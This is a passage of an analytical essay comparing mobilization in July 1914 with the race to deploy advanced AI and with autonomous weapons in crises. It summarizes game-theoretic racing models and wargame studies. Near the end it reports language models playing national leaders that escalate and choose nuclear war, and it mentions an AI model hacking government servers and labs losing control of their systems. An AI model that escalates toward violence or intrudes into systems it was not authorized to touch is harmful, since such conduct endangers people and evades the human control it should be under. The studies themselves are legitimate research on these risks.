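| Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, Austro-Hungarian chief of staff | A full Russian attack on his forces in Galicia while they were still deploying |

Some of these men were arguing for mobilization at the time, so they had reason to exaggerate the danger of delay. But their fears matched what they thought an enemy could gain by secrecy. In practice, governments noticed most secret preparations within 6 to 18 hours and decided how to respond in one or two days. Van Evera estimates that a country could gain two to four days at most by mobilizing before an enemy that would otherwise have gone first. Leaders said a lead of one to three days would matter.

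It is much less clear that such a lead would have decided anything. France and Germany ordered mobilization within the same hour, and the German army still reached the outskirts of the Paris region within five weeks. Russia ordered general mobilization two days before Germany and invaded East Prussia in mid-August, earlier than the Germans had expected, but it lost an army at Tannenberg by the end of the month. Alexander von Kluck, who commanded the German right wing in France, later claimed that starting three days earlier would have brought a more decisive victory, but he was explaining a failed campaign and nobody can test the claim.

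Not every military leader was so worried about delay. Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, said at one point that Germany could safely mobilize two or three days after Russia because it would still finish first. At other times he wanted to mobilize at once.

### Whether the politicians lost control

The historian Marc Trachtenberg has argued since 1990 that Europe's statesmen knew mobilization meant war and did not lose control. He returned to the question in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017). He cites the Russians' secrecy as evidence that they knew the risk, since harmless measures would not have needed hiding. A Russian military document from November 1912 had recommended using "clever diplomatic negotiations" to lull the enemy while the army prepared.

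Trachtenberg also disputes the view that diplomats were close to a settlement when the armies interrupted them. Until 29 July, German leaders thought that Russia was bluffing. After learning of Russia's partial mobilization, Bethmann Hollweg told Vienna at 3 a.m. on 30 July to accept a negotiated solution, because Germany would not let its ally drag it into a world war. Grey became more active at about the same time. By 31 July he was ready to tell France and Russia that Britain would stay out if they rejected a reasonable German proposal. News of Russia's general mobilization had probably reached Berlin before he sent that offer.

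So the military measures helped to start the serious bargaining that the general mobilization then cut short. Trachtenberg calls the argument that mobilization cut it short "largely correct", but adds that there would have been little bargaining to interrupt without the danger of war.

Van Evera, by contrast, thinks Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of Russia's partial mobilization, before it knew of the general one. If so, the Russian generals' refusal to mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone mattered less than Taylor's argument requires. On 29 July the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, warned the Russians that even a partial mobilization would compel Germany to mobilize. But Bethmann Hollweg's telegram a few hours later is hard to reconcile with a firm decision for war. Trachtenberg suggests that the chancellor felt pulled both ways that night, which fits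 the evidence better than a settled plan to attack or a settled wish for peace.

In *"Military Doomsday Machine"?* (2011), Holger Herwig rejects the timetable thesis outright, arguing that a small group of leaders in each capital chose war after weighing the alternatives. Generals had often asked for war before. Conrad had done so for years, and his government had refused each time. Nicholas and Wilhelm both refused during the crisis before their advisers persuaded them. Herwig still concedes that any general staff that relaxed its schedule would have put itself at a disadvantage, so the timetables may still have influenced the politicians' choice without removing it.

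Trachtenberg understates how hard it is to establish what the politicians knew. Jagow warned the Russians that Germany would mobilize if they did, but he did not tell them about Liège. The tsar's request on 1 August suggests that he still hoped the two armies could face each other across the frontier while diplomats talked. Russia's leaders probably knew that general mobilization made war very likely, but they may not have known that it would leave only days for diplomacy.

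Even if the leaders had fully understood what mobilization meant, they would still have been under pressure to act quickly. In Schelling's model, the case for moving first grows with both the chance of attack and the disadvantage of moving second. Sazonov addressed the first when he told the tsar on 30 July that there was no hope of peace, and the generals addressed the second when they warned about delay. A leader who knew that mobilization meant war could accept both arguments and mobilize sooner because of them.

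The political scientist Jack Levy thinks leaders had limited room to maneuver, and that it shrank as the crisis went on. By his account, the chance of war was already high at the time of the assassination because of the alliances and what each government wanted. Bethmann Hollweg's conduct supports the view that important choices came early. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 1969) describes him as taking a "calculated risk" by backing a local war against Serbia, knowing that it might become a war with Russia and France.

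The time pressure did not affect all the powers equally. France moved its troops back a few kilometers from the border and let Germany take the blame for acting first. Germany waited for Russia to order mobilization, though officers in the Prussian war ministry complained angrily about the lost day. Both governments thought that political support at home, and British help or neutrality, were worth a short delay. Russia had the strongest reason to hurry because it was the slowest to mobilize. But an early start that made Russia feel safer also put Germany in more danger, because it used up the time on which the German plan depended.

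### How early Russia mobilized

Sean McMeekin puts more of the blame on Russia than most historians do. In *The Russian Origins of the First World War* and *July 1914*, he treats the preparatory measures of late July as the real beginning of Russian mobilization. Žukas summarizes McMeekin's view that the men around the tsar were already preparing for war while the tsar and the kaiser exchanged peaceful telegrams. The American historian Sidney Fay had already written in the 1920s that Russia had a five-day head start.

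Several pieces of evidence support an early date. On 26 July the French ambassador reported secret preparations in the districts of Warsaw, Vilna and St Petersburg. Those districts faced Germany, so the measures were not aimed at Austria-Hungary alone. On 29 July Sazonov falsely assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany. The next day the French advised the Russians to claim that they were slowing their preparations while continuing them. General Sergei Dobrorolsky, who ran the Russian army's mobilization section, later wrote that the war was already decided after the meeting of 24 July.

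Trachtenberg thinks Dobrorolsky overstated his case, though he agrees that the Russian measures raised the danger sharply. Those measures also explain some of the German generals' behavior. Research on German intelligence has shown that the generals knew a good deal about what Russia was doing. Before that research, the German historian Fritz Fischer, who held Germany chiefly responsible for the war, had described them as simply eager to begin it. On 28 July, Moltke wrote that Germany's military situation was getting worse from day to day.

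But preparing to mobilize is different from mobilizing, and Russian officers knew the difference. Their main objection to a partial mobilization on 29 July was that it would make a general one impossible. They would have had no reason to say so if general mobilization had already been under way for four days. Germany did not treat Russia's early measures as a reason to mobilize either. It had known about them since 27 July and waited until after Russia ordered general mobilization.

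Other critics think the exact order of mobilization matters little. Fischer argued that Germany would have gone to war even if Russia had not mobilized. Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg in *New Light on 1914?*, says that Russia and France mobilized because they expected war within days, whereas Germany preferred a continental war to a settlement. The evidence for secret preparations supports McMeekin's claim that Russia started early, but it does not show that Russia had decided on war. A government that feared a German attack would also have had reason to prepare early and hide it.

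### What a different German plan might have changed

Taylor was wrong to claim that timetables imposed the war. No timetable made Germany give its blank check or Austria-Hungary declare war on Serbia, and on 29 July the tsar stopped a general mobilization with a single order. But time pressure helped Sazonov and the generals change the tsar's mind the next day. Van Evera similarly calls the war preemptive "in some modest measure."

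The timetable argument is most convincing for Germany, because its army could not mobilize and then wait. If Moltke had kept his uncle's plan to defend in the west, with no attack on Liège, Germany could have answered Russia on 1 August by mobilizing and holding its troops at the frontier. The tsar had promised not to provoke a clash, and French troops had moved back from the border. Austria-Hungary was still at war with Serbia, but the great powers might have had a week or more to negotiate. Van Evera thinks that even if negotiations had failed, the war might have stayed in Eastern Europe.

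Extra time would have helped only if German leaders had used it to make peace, and they were divided over whether to do so. On 30 July, Bethmann Hollweg told Vienna to accept a negotiated solution while Moltke was urging it to mobilize against Russia.

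## The race to deploy advanced AI first

The generals of 1914 feared losing two or three days, whereas countries racing to deploy advanced AI would fear losing months. How dangerous that fear is depends on what the first country to deploy gains and how long it keeps the advantage.

### What a country gains by deploying first

The gain forecasters stress most comes from using AI to build better AI. A laboratory that uses its newest model in its own research can finish the next one sooner, and that model then speeds up work on its successor. The laboratory can do this without selling the model or even announcing it.

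By late 2026, AI had begun to speed up AI research. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the increase. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a laboratory's staff would have to work around five times as fast to double its overall rate of progress.

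The estimate changed forecasts of when AGI will arrive. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress. In November, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed the work. It also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would more than meet the usual definition of AGI.

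The group's forecasts have changed considerably. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little change in their expectations in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Even the most aggressive version of their model then implied less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup as large as the one they inferred from METR's work in November. The newest forecast therefore depends heavily on an estimate for one company, and METR itself would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

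Deploying first also brings gains outside the laboratory. A country with a strong model can repair its own software before rivals find the flaws, and meanwhile search its rivals' networks. Its armed forces can use the model to analyze intelligence or design weapons. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), also lists influence over technical standards and early access to markets. It cites an estimate that AI could be worth up to $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year to the world economy.

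### How long a lead lasts

Since 2023, every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of what models can do, has come from the United States. Epoch AI, the research group that compiles the index, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. It also finds that models anyone can download have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. However, Stanford University's annual AI Index found that the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models had largely closed, according to Caixin Global (2026).

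Both findings can be true, because a small difference in scores may still take months to close. The estimated lag also depends on the method, because laboratories release models at intervals and a follower's score rarely matches an earlier leader's exactly. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst has to compare the follower with the next model above or below it, or fit a curve through the scores.

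A seven-month lead also means a larger gap in capability than it once did. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Suppose a leader seven months ahead doubles its pace by using a new model for research, and its rival does the same when it reaches that level seven months later. By then the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in 14 months at the old rate. The rival is still seven months behind, but the gap in capability has doubled.

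Even a larger gap might not give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a country might need to be many steps ahead of its rival, not one. It also describes several ways the rival could stay close, such as stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. On a five-level scale of security, where the top level would keep out the best-funded state spies, experts generally place AI companies at two or three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted that the companies could reach four or five within months. Lifland and colleagues are still worried about theft in late 2026. They think China could probably steal the method for training an automated researcher, and perhaps the weights too.

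A rival can also distill a model, which means training its own system on the model's outputs. This requires only the access that any customer has. Catching up is also easier than advancing the frontier when extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns.

The need to manufacture weapons and train armed forces may slow the leader down more than theft does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the researchers Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it unlikely that any country would quickly turn AI into military dominance. A model might quickly design a better drone, but an army would still need factories to mass-produce it and units trained to use it. This delay matters less for cyber operations, which need no new factories.

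Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not rule out a large lead. If AI finds much more efficient ways to train AI, progress could speed up without more chips. AI might also help laboratories prevent theft. But a company moving that fast would be more likely to lose control of its own systems, and then no country would hold the advantage.

### Tan's model of deployment at an expected loss

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) shows how two states might each deploy dangerous AI even though both expect to lose by it. The paper uses "preemption" as economists do, to mean moving before a competitor, and neither state in the model attacks the other.

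V is the value of a safe AGI and I the cost of deploying it. The chance that it is safe is π (pi). If it is not safe, a catastrophe costs each state D. S is the share of the value that goes to the state that did not deploy, the follower. The leader's and follower's expected payoffs are

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly all the gains, so the follower gets almost nothing. But the follower would still suffer the full catastrophe if an AGI got out of control, because the harm would cross borders.

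A state would sooner lead than follow when L is greater than F. The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs and cancels out, which leaves

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

However terrible the catastrophe, it has no effect on this condition. It does affect whether deployment is worthwhile at all. L is greater than zero only when

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

When V lies between these two thresholds, a state expects to lose by deploying but to lose more by letting its rival deploy. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

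For example, let V be 40, I be 10 and S be zero, with an 80 percent chance that the AGI is safe.

| | Catastrophe costs each state 200 | Catastrophe costs each state 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from deploying first | −18 | −58 |
| Payoff if the rival deploys first | −40 | −80 |
| Gain from leading instead of following | 22 | 22 |
| V above which leading beats following | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| V above which deployment has a positive expected value | 62.5 | 112.5 |

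Doubling the damage leaves the gain from going first at 22 and makes the suicide region twice as wide. Tan infers that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by frightening governments unless it also led them to change the payoffs.

Fear of a catastrophe can even speed up the race. Suppose a state thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, but its rival's only 70 percent. Letting the rival go first is then worth −60 in the first column, so the gain from leading rises from 22 to 42. In the second column, the gain rises to 62. Therefore, if a government trusts its own engineers more than its rival's, the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the more reason it has to hurry.

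Hurrying leaves the two states less time for safety research. Tan assumes that such research makes AGI safer, with diminishing returns. By his formula, if a given period of research brings the chance that AGI is safe to 80 percent, a second period of the same length brings it to 96 percent. Deploying first would then be worth 20.4 in the first column instead of −18.

Tan contrasts the AI race with nuclear deterrence. A state that decides against a nuclear first strike normally survives, so its payoff from waiting is about zero. It suffers retaliation only if it attacks, so the threat of greater damage deters it more.

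But the same could be true of AGI if neither state deployed. F is the payoff to a state whose rival deploys. If both wait, neither pays for deployment or risks a catastrophe, so each gets zero. In the first column, a government that was sure its rival would wait would get zero by waiting and −18 by deploying, so it would wait too.

A government unsure of its rival's plans would face the same calculation as Schelling's two nervous states. Suppose that if both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first. Deploying is then the better choice only if the government thinks its rival is more than 62 percent likely to deploy. If the loss from a catastrophe rises to 400, the threshold rises to 84 percent, so a worse catastrophe does deter deployment once mutual restraint is possible.

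Tan answers that the race is already under way, so each state assumes its rival will accelerate. That may be right, but then the result depends as much on what governments believe about each other as on the size of the prize.

### When restraint is in a country's interest

Abraham and colleagues start earlier, when two countries are choosing how fast to develop AGI. Each can keep to a baseline pace or accelerate by spending less on safety. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. A country that keeps to the baseline pace while its rival accelerates has a probability x of winning, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which covers harm from misuse, great-power conflict and loss of control.

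With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.3, a country can expect these payoffs:

| | The rival holds back | The rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **This country holds back** | 60 | 44 − c |
| **This country accelerates** | 76 − c | 60 − c |

If the rival accelerates, c appears in both payoffs and cancels, just as in Tan's model. If the rival holds back, only acceleration brings the cost, and it pays only while c is below 16. In general, mutual restraint is stable when

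c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

The right-hand side is the gain in the chance of winning multiplied by how much better it is to win than to come second. When c is smaller than this, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. When c is larger, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual acceleration, so each country still has to believe that the other will hold back.

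In a longer version of the game, AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does the countries earn ordinary returns from their AI. Careful development might earn more in the meantime, which would favor restraint, but this matters less as AGI gets closer. If c is 10 in the example above, a country that accelerates against a restrained rival gains 6 when AGI arrives. With a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round, careful development must earn only about 0.7 more per round to keep both countries from accelerating. With a 50 percent chance, it must earn 6 more. If the forecasts of November 2026 are right, this reason for restraint is now weak.

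*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a country's own interest. In its model, a country can race or pause. Pausing lowers a country's chance of winning but removes the 15 percent chance of catastrophe that follows if a racing country wins.

For two evenly matched countries, their formulas give the thresholds below. Each figure is how bad a catastrophe must be, in multiples of the value of winning safely, before a country prefers to pause.

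| | If the rival also pauses | Even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low technical uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher technical uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30 percent, low technical uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

For values between the two figures in a table row, a country will pause only if it trusts the other to pause too. Uncertainty about the technology favors a pause because it makes cutting corners less likely to decide who wins.

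Getting both countries to pause is harder when one has a clear lead. Suppose the conditions in the first row hold, except that one country would have an 88 percent chance of winning if both behaved alike, and both think a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader then pauses whatever its rival does, but the laggard races because cutting corners raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. On these assumptions, an American lead would make Washington more willing to pause and Beijing less willing.

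Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium may be closer than people assume, because experts and the public have grown more worried about losing control of AI since 2023. They also point to the safety institutes governments have founded. Both are weak evidence of what governments would give up. In July 2025 the White House still put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan. The term "pause" is also misleading, because in the model one of the two countries still ends up with superintelligence after both have paused, and with no risk. A real moratorium might leave both without it.

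### Why the models disagree

The models give opposite results mainly because they differ on what a country gains by holding back. In Tan's model it gains nothing, because its rival deploys anyway and the danger is the same. In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries can avoid the danger if both hold back. In Roussel and colleagues' model, it helps even if only one country pauses, because that country may still win, in which case no catastrophe follows.

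The size of the prize matters in all three. In the first column of Tan's example, the reason to go first disappears once the follower can expect a little over a third of AGI's value. Theft, distillation and slow adoption would all raise the follower's share, so they might calm the race, provided governments expected them to work in time.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a conclusion close to Roussel's without a formal model of the race. They start from payoffs that a supporter of racing might accept: 4 for racing alone, 3 each if neither races, 2 each if both do, and 0 for holding back alone. They argue that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Safety tests are also of little use to a laboratory that would fall too far behind if it stopped when a model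 failed one. Safe technology would not by itself prevent misuse or war. For these reasons they lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a decisive strategic advantage is doubtful.

On the revised numbers, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it gets 1 instead of 0 by racing if the rival races. Racing is therefore never the worse choice, so the case against it needs the further claim that one country's restraint makes the other less likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum made this claim in 2025, arguing that no real race to AGI had begun and that a country that started one might bring about the competition it feared. This is where they disagree with Tan, who treats the rival's decision as already made.

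### Deployment compared with mobilization

A country can deploy AI much less visibly than it can mobilize an army. Berlin had reliable confirmation of Russia's general mobilization in less than a day, but a laboratory can use a model in its own research for months while outsiders guess at the effect. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Even when Anthropic gave METR unusual access, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

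This kind of secrecy avoids the sudden public alarm that a mobilization poster caused, but a rival can still imagine the worst. Tan thinks reliable monitoring would calm a race while both sides were far from AGI, because the leading side could take its time if it knew it was safe from being overtaken. Near the end, he thinks monitoring could have the opposite effect, because a state that saw its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system.

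Mobilization also took effect quickly and on a known schedule. Germany needed about two weeks, so its generals could work out how far each day's delay would set them back. The gains from AI in factories and armies may take years to appear, and nobody has a timetable for them. A government that learned of a rival's new model would rarely have to respond overnight. It would have less time if AI kept speeding up AI research, but forecasts of that acceleration are still in months.

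Mobilization and AI deployment are both hard to reverse. The tsar canceled his first order for general mobilization before it went out, but said that he could not halt the second. A company can switch off a model that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that it has published or that a spy has copied. A government may also be reluctant to withdraw a system that its economy depends on. In Tan's model, the first deployment ends the game. That would be realistic for an AGI that escaped human control or gave its owner lasting dominance, but it does not describe the models that companies deploy today.

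Mobilizing in 1914 and deploying AI differ most in how they threaten the other side. Mobilization put an army at a neighbor's border and, in Germany's case, across it. When a country uses AI to speed up research or run its factories, its rival loses no territory and can still retaliate with every weapon it had before. Any harm comes later, from what the leading country chooses to do with its advantage or from an accident that would hurt both.

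A rush to deploy is therefore not by itself a reason to attack. The players in these models can only hurry or hold back, and war is not an option. A government that fears coming second can spend more, cut safety work or steal its rival's AI models, and each of these is far less dangerous to it than attacking a nuclear power. To prefer an attack, it would have to believe that the rival's AI would soon leave it defenseless and that striking first would prevent this with losses it could bear.

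## Automated weapons and decision systems in a crisis

A government might also find itself at war without having chosen to attack, because automated weapons it had deployed for defence started the fighting. Some historians blame the railway timetables of 1914 for leaving politicians little time, committing forces in advance and making it dangerous to pause. Automated weapons could have the same effects within minutes.

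Armed forces can use AI at three levels. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each shot. AI can also sort intelligence or suggest actions for commanders, who still make the decision. In nuclear forces, it can help detect incoming missiles, and a government could in principle let it order a launch.

### A clash between two sides' machines

Suppose two rival states patrol the same strait with drones and uncrewed boats. In quiet times each machine needs an operator's approval before it fires. In a crisis each navy expects the other to jam its radio links, and a missile fired at close range would hit before an operator could reply. Both navies therefore allow their machines to fire in self-defense without approval, and neither knows exactly what rules the other has set.

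| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Start | One of A's drones flies toward one of B's boats to identify it. |
| 20 seconds | The boat's software classifies the approach as an attack and jams the drone. |
| 25 seconds | A's software treats jamming as the start of an attack, and two more drones fire on the boat. |
| 1 minute | B's other boats fire at the drones and at the crewed ship that launched them. |
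| 5 minutes | Officers on A's ship report that B has attacked them. B's officers report that A fired first. |
| 15 minutes | Both defense ministers learn that a battle is under way and that sailors have died. |

Each rule made sense to the officers who wrote it. A's officers expected a real enemy to jam their drones before striking, and B's officers did not want to lose a boat while waiting for an operator to decide. Together the rules turned an inspection into a battle. Like the German plan to seize Liège, the rules committed forces before anyone knew what the crisis would be about, and the politicians may never have read them.

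Either government could now order its machines to stop. Suppose that a side that stops while the other fights on loses four ships, and that each side loses two if both fight on. If both stop, neither loses any more ships. A side that fights on after its rival has stopped loses no ships but suffers political damage as bad as losing one. A does better to stop only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to stop as well. If faster weapons raised the loss from stopping alone to seven ships, that threshold would rise to five-sixths. A would also have to judge B's intentions from what B's machines had just done, even though B's leaders had not chosen those actions.

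*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame in which human players faced a confrontation involving autonomous systems. The players set their machines to different degrees of autonomy to signal resolve, and the machines' speed led to unintended escalation. One game cannot show how often that would happen, and Wong and colleagues recommended playing more scenarios. They also suggested learning from past accidents in which autonomous systems fired on friendly forces or civilians. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, largely automated American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

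A clash could even begin with software that no government had deployed. In June 2026 an OpenAI model hacked into Australian government servers. Cory Alpert, writing in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), takes this as a sign that hostile acts could occur without any political decision. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. A Chinese ministry that found the same intrusion during a crisis over Taiwan might not believe it was an accident.

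### Rules for autonomous weapons

Activists say that armed drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in some conflicts, but armed forces do not yet use them widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on such weapons by 2028, leaving open whether it would be binding. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed. The talks centered on a convention whose members decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

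The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the American military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the plan on 30 September. In a memo of 30 November, the two officials leading the project promised that the command will begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress has to authorize a new combatant command, but the officials added that if it does not act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

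The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons. These weapons do not have to choose their own targets. But a few operators cannot approve every shot from hundreds of drones, especially when an enemy is jamming the links, so a larger fleet gives commanders a stronger reason to delegate targeting decisions to the weapons.

CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) warned that belief in an AI race would push every country to deploy unsafe systems. The 2026 dates fit that warning fairly well. If both timetables hold, the American command will be operating before diplomats finish a text.

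### AI advice to commanders

When AI only advises, a person still decides, but often with less time and less ability to check the advice. A president whose software estimated a 90 percent chance of attack would be in much the same position as Sazonov, who could not check what his generals told him about the train schedules.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, point out that commanders who rely on a model may carry out its proposals with little thought, which in practice leaves the decisions to the model. According to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), a group of experts convened by RAND feared that commanders might launch strikes on the advice of AI assistants that somebody had fed false information.

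Scholars disagree about whether AI would give leaders better or worse advice than they get now. James Johnson argued in 2020 that decision-support tools would be destabilizing because they replace human empathy, intuition and critical thinking. Rendall and colleagues accept that AI might make decisions more rational, but add that systems short of superintelligence may miss things that people grasp without effort, and that an adversary can manipulate such systems.

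The largest test so far suggests that a commander who checks a language model's advice by asking again may get a different answer. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others.

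### AI in nuclear warning and launch

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm to be false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. Better software might have prevented it, but if the Soviet Union had let the system order a launch, nobody would have considered whether an attack with only five missiles was plausible.

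Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but not Israel or North Korea. According to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*, a senior American defense official told *The Washington Post* in February 2026 that it was still policy to keep "a human in the loop".

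These promises are weaker than they sound. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that states have no shared understanding of terms such as "human control" and "human in the loop". Even a president with six minutes to accept or reject a computer's recommendation can count as being in the loop. Foreign inspectors also have no way to check what a nuclear command's software does.

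In the 1980s the Soviet Union introduced Perimeter, a system known in the West as the "dead hand", which came close to automating nuclear retaliation. By most accounts, leaders would switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it lost contact with the leadership, authority to retaliate would pass to officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. The officers would still have decided whether to launch, but they would have relied on the sensor readings.

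The dead hand may have made a crisis safer in one respect, because Soviet leaders who trusted it had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. If they waited and were killed, their missiles would still launch. However, faulty sensors could have brought the system a step closer to launching after an accident. The Soviet government also kept the system secret, so it could do little to deter the United States.

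Rendall and colleagues think automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz in 2025 gives this some support, finding that threats backed by automated nuclear systems may be more credible because they leave people less control. If so, a government that wanted to frighten its rival would gain by giving up some of its ability to stop a launch.

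### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested how language models behave when they play national leaders. In each simulation, a single model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. The researchers used five models and three opening situations, and ran each combination ten times.

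All five models escalated to some degree, even when the game began without a conflict. The researchers scored each country's behavior by subtracting two points for a peaceful action and adding 60 for a nuclear one. Without an initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. In some games, scores rose by more than half in a single turn.

The models tested, all now long out of date, rarely ordered nuclear strikes. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did. Strikes made up about 0.2 percent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7 percent of those of a version of GPT-4 without safety training. In one game, GPT-3.5's stated reason for a full nuclear attack was preventive, to remove a neighbor's new nuclear arsenal.

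The games in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) come closer to July 1914 because many of them had a deadline. Three models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced.

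GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Payne placed every action on a scale where 450 meant the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war. The median of GPT-5.2's highest moves was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Against the other two models, it lost every game without a deadline but won six of eight with one. The deadlines came with different stories, however, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story.

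The game also included accidents, which had a small probability of replacing a nuclear-level move with one that was one to three steps higher. Only the side that made the move learned that it was an accident. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower move and an accident raised it to all-out war. Leaders who escalate almost to that level, intending to stop there, are relying on no accident happening.

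One of Payne's scenarios was about fear of a first strike. Gemini 3 Flash, playing against GPT-5.2, deliberately chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. In the same scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 described Schelling's problem, writing that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and reduced its level of force.

### How much the games reveal about governments

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of Payne's games. No model ever made a concession. These results depend heavily on the rules, which gave territory to whichever side escalated further. A game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. A side that struck alone could win without facing the retaliation on which nuclear deterrence depends.

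Jensen and colleagues got a very different result when they asked models single questions. The models recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of answers about escalation and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. Part of the gap arises because each of Payne's games gave the models many chances to use nuclear weapons. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two decisions per turn. If every decision carried a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, a little under half of the games would include it. The rest of the gap must come from the models, the rules or the way earlier moves in a long contest affect later ones.

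Few studies compare models with people. In 2024 Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models a scenario about a crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts, and changes in the scenario easily altered the models' choices. Rivera and colleagues cite a similar, older finding that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues tested newer models but have no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether these models are also more aggressive than experts.

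These experiments are more useful as tests of AI advisers than as forecasts of war. An army that plans to consult a model in a crisis should know beforehand if the model is restrained in ordinary tests but aggressive under a deadline. A forecast of war would also have to account for ministers who argue, officers who hesitate, leaders who do not want to die, and governments that can telephone each other.

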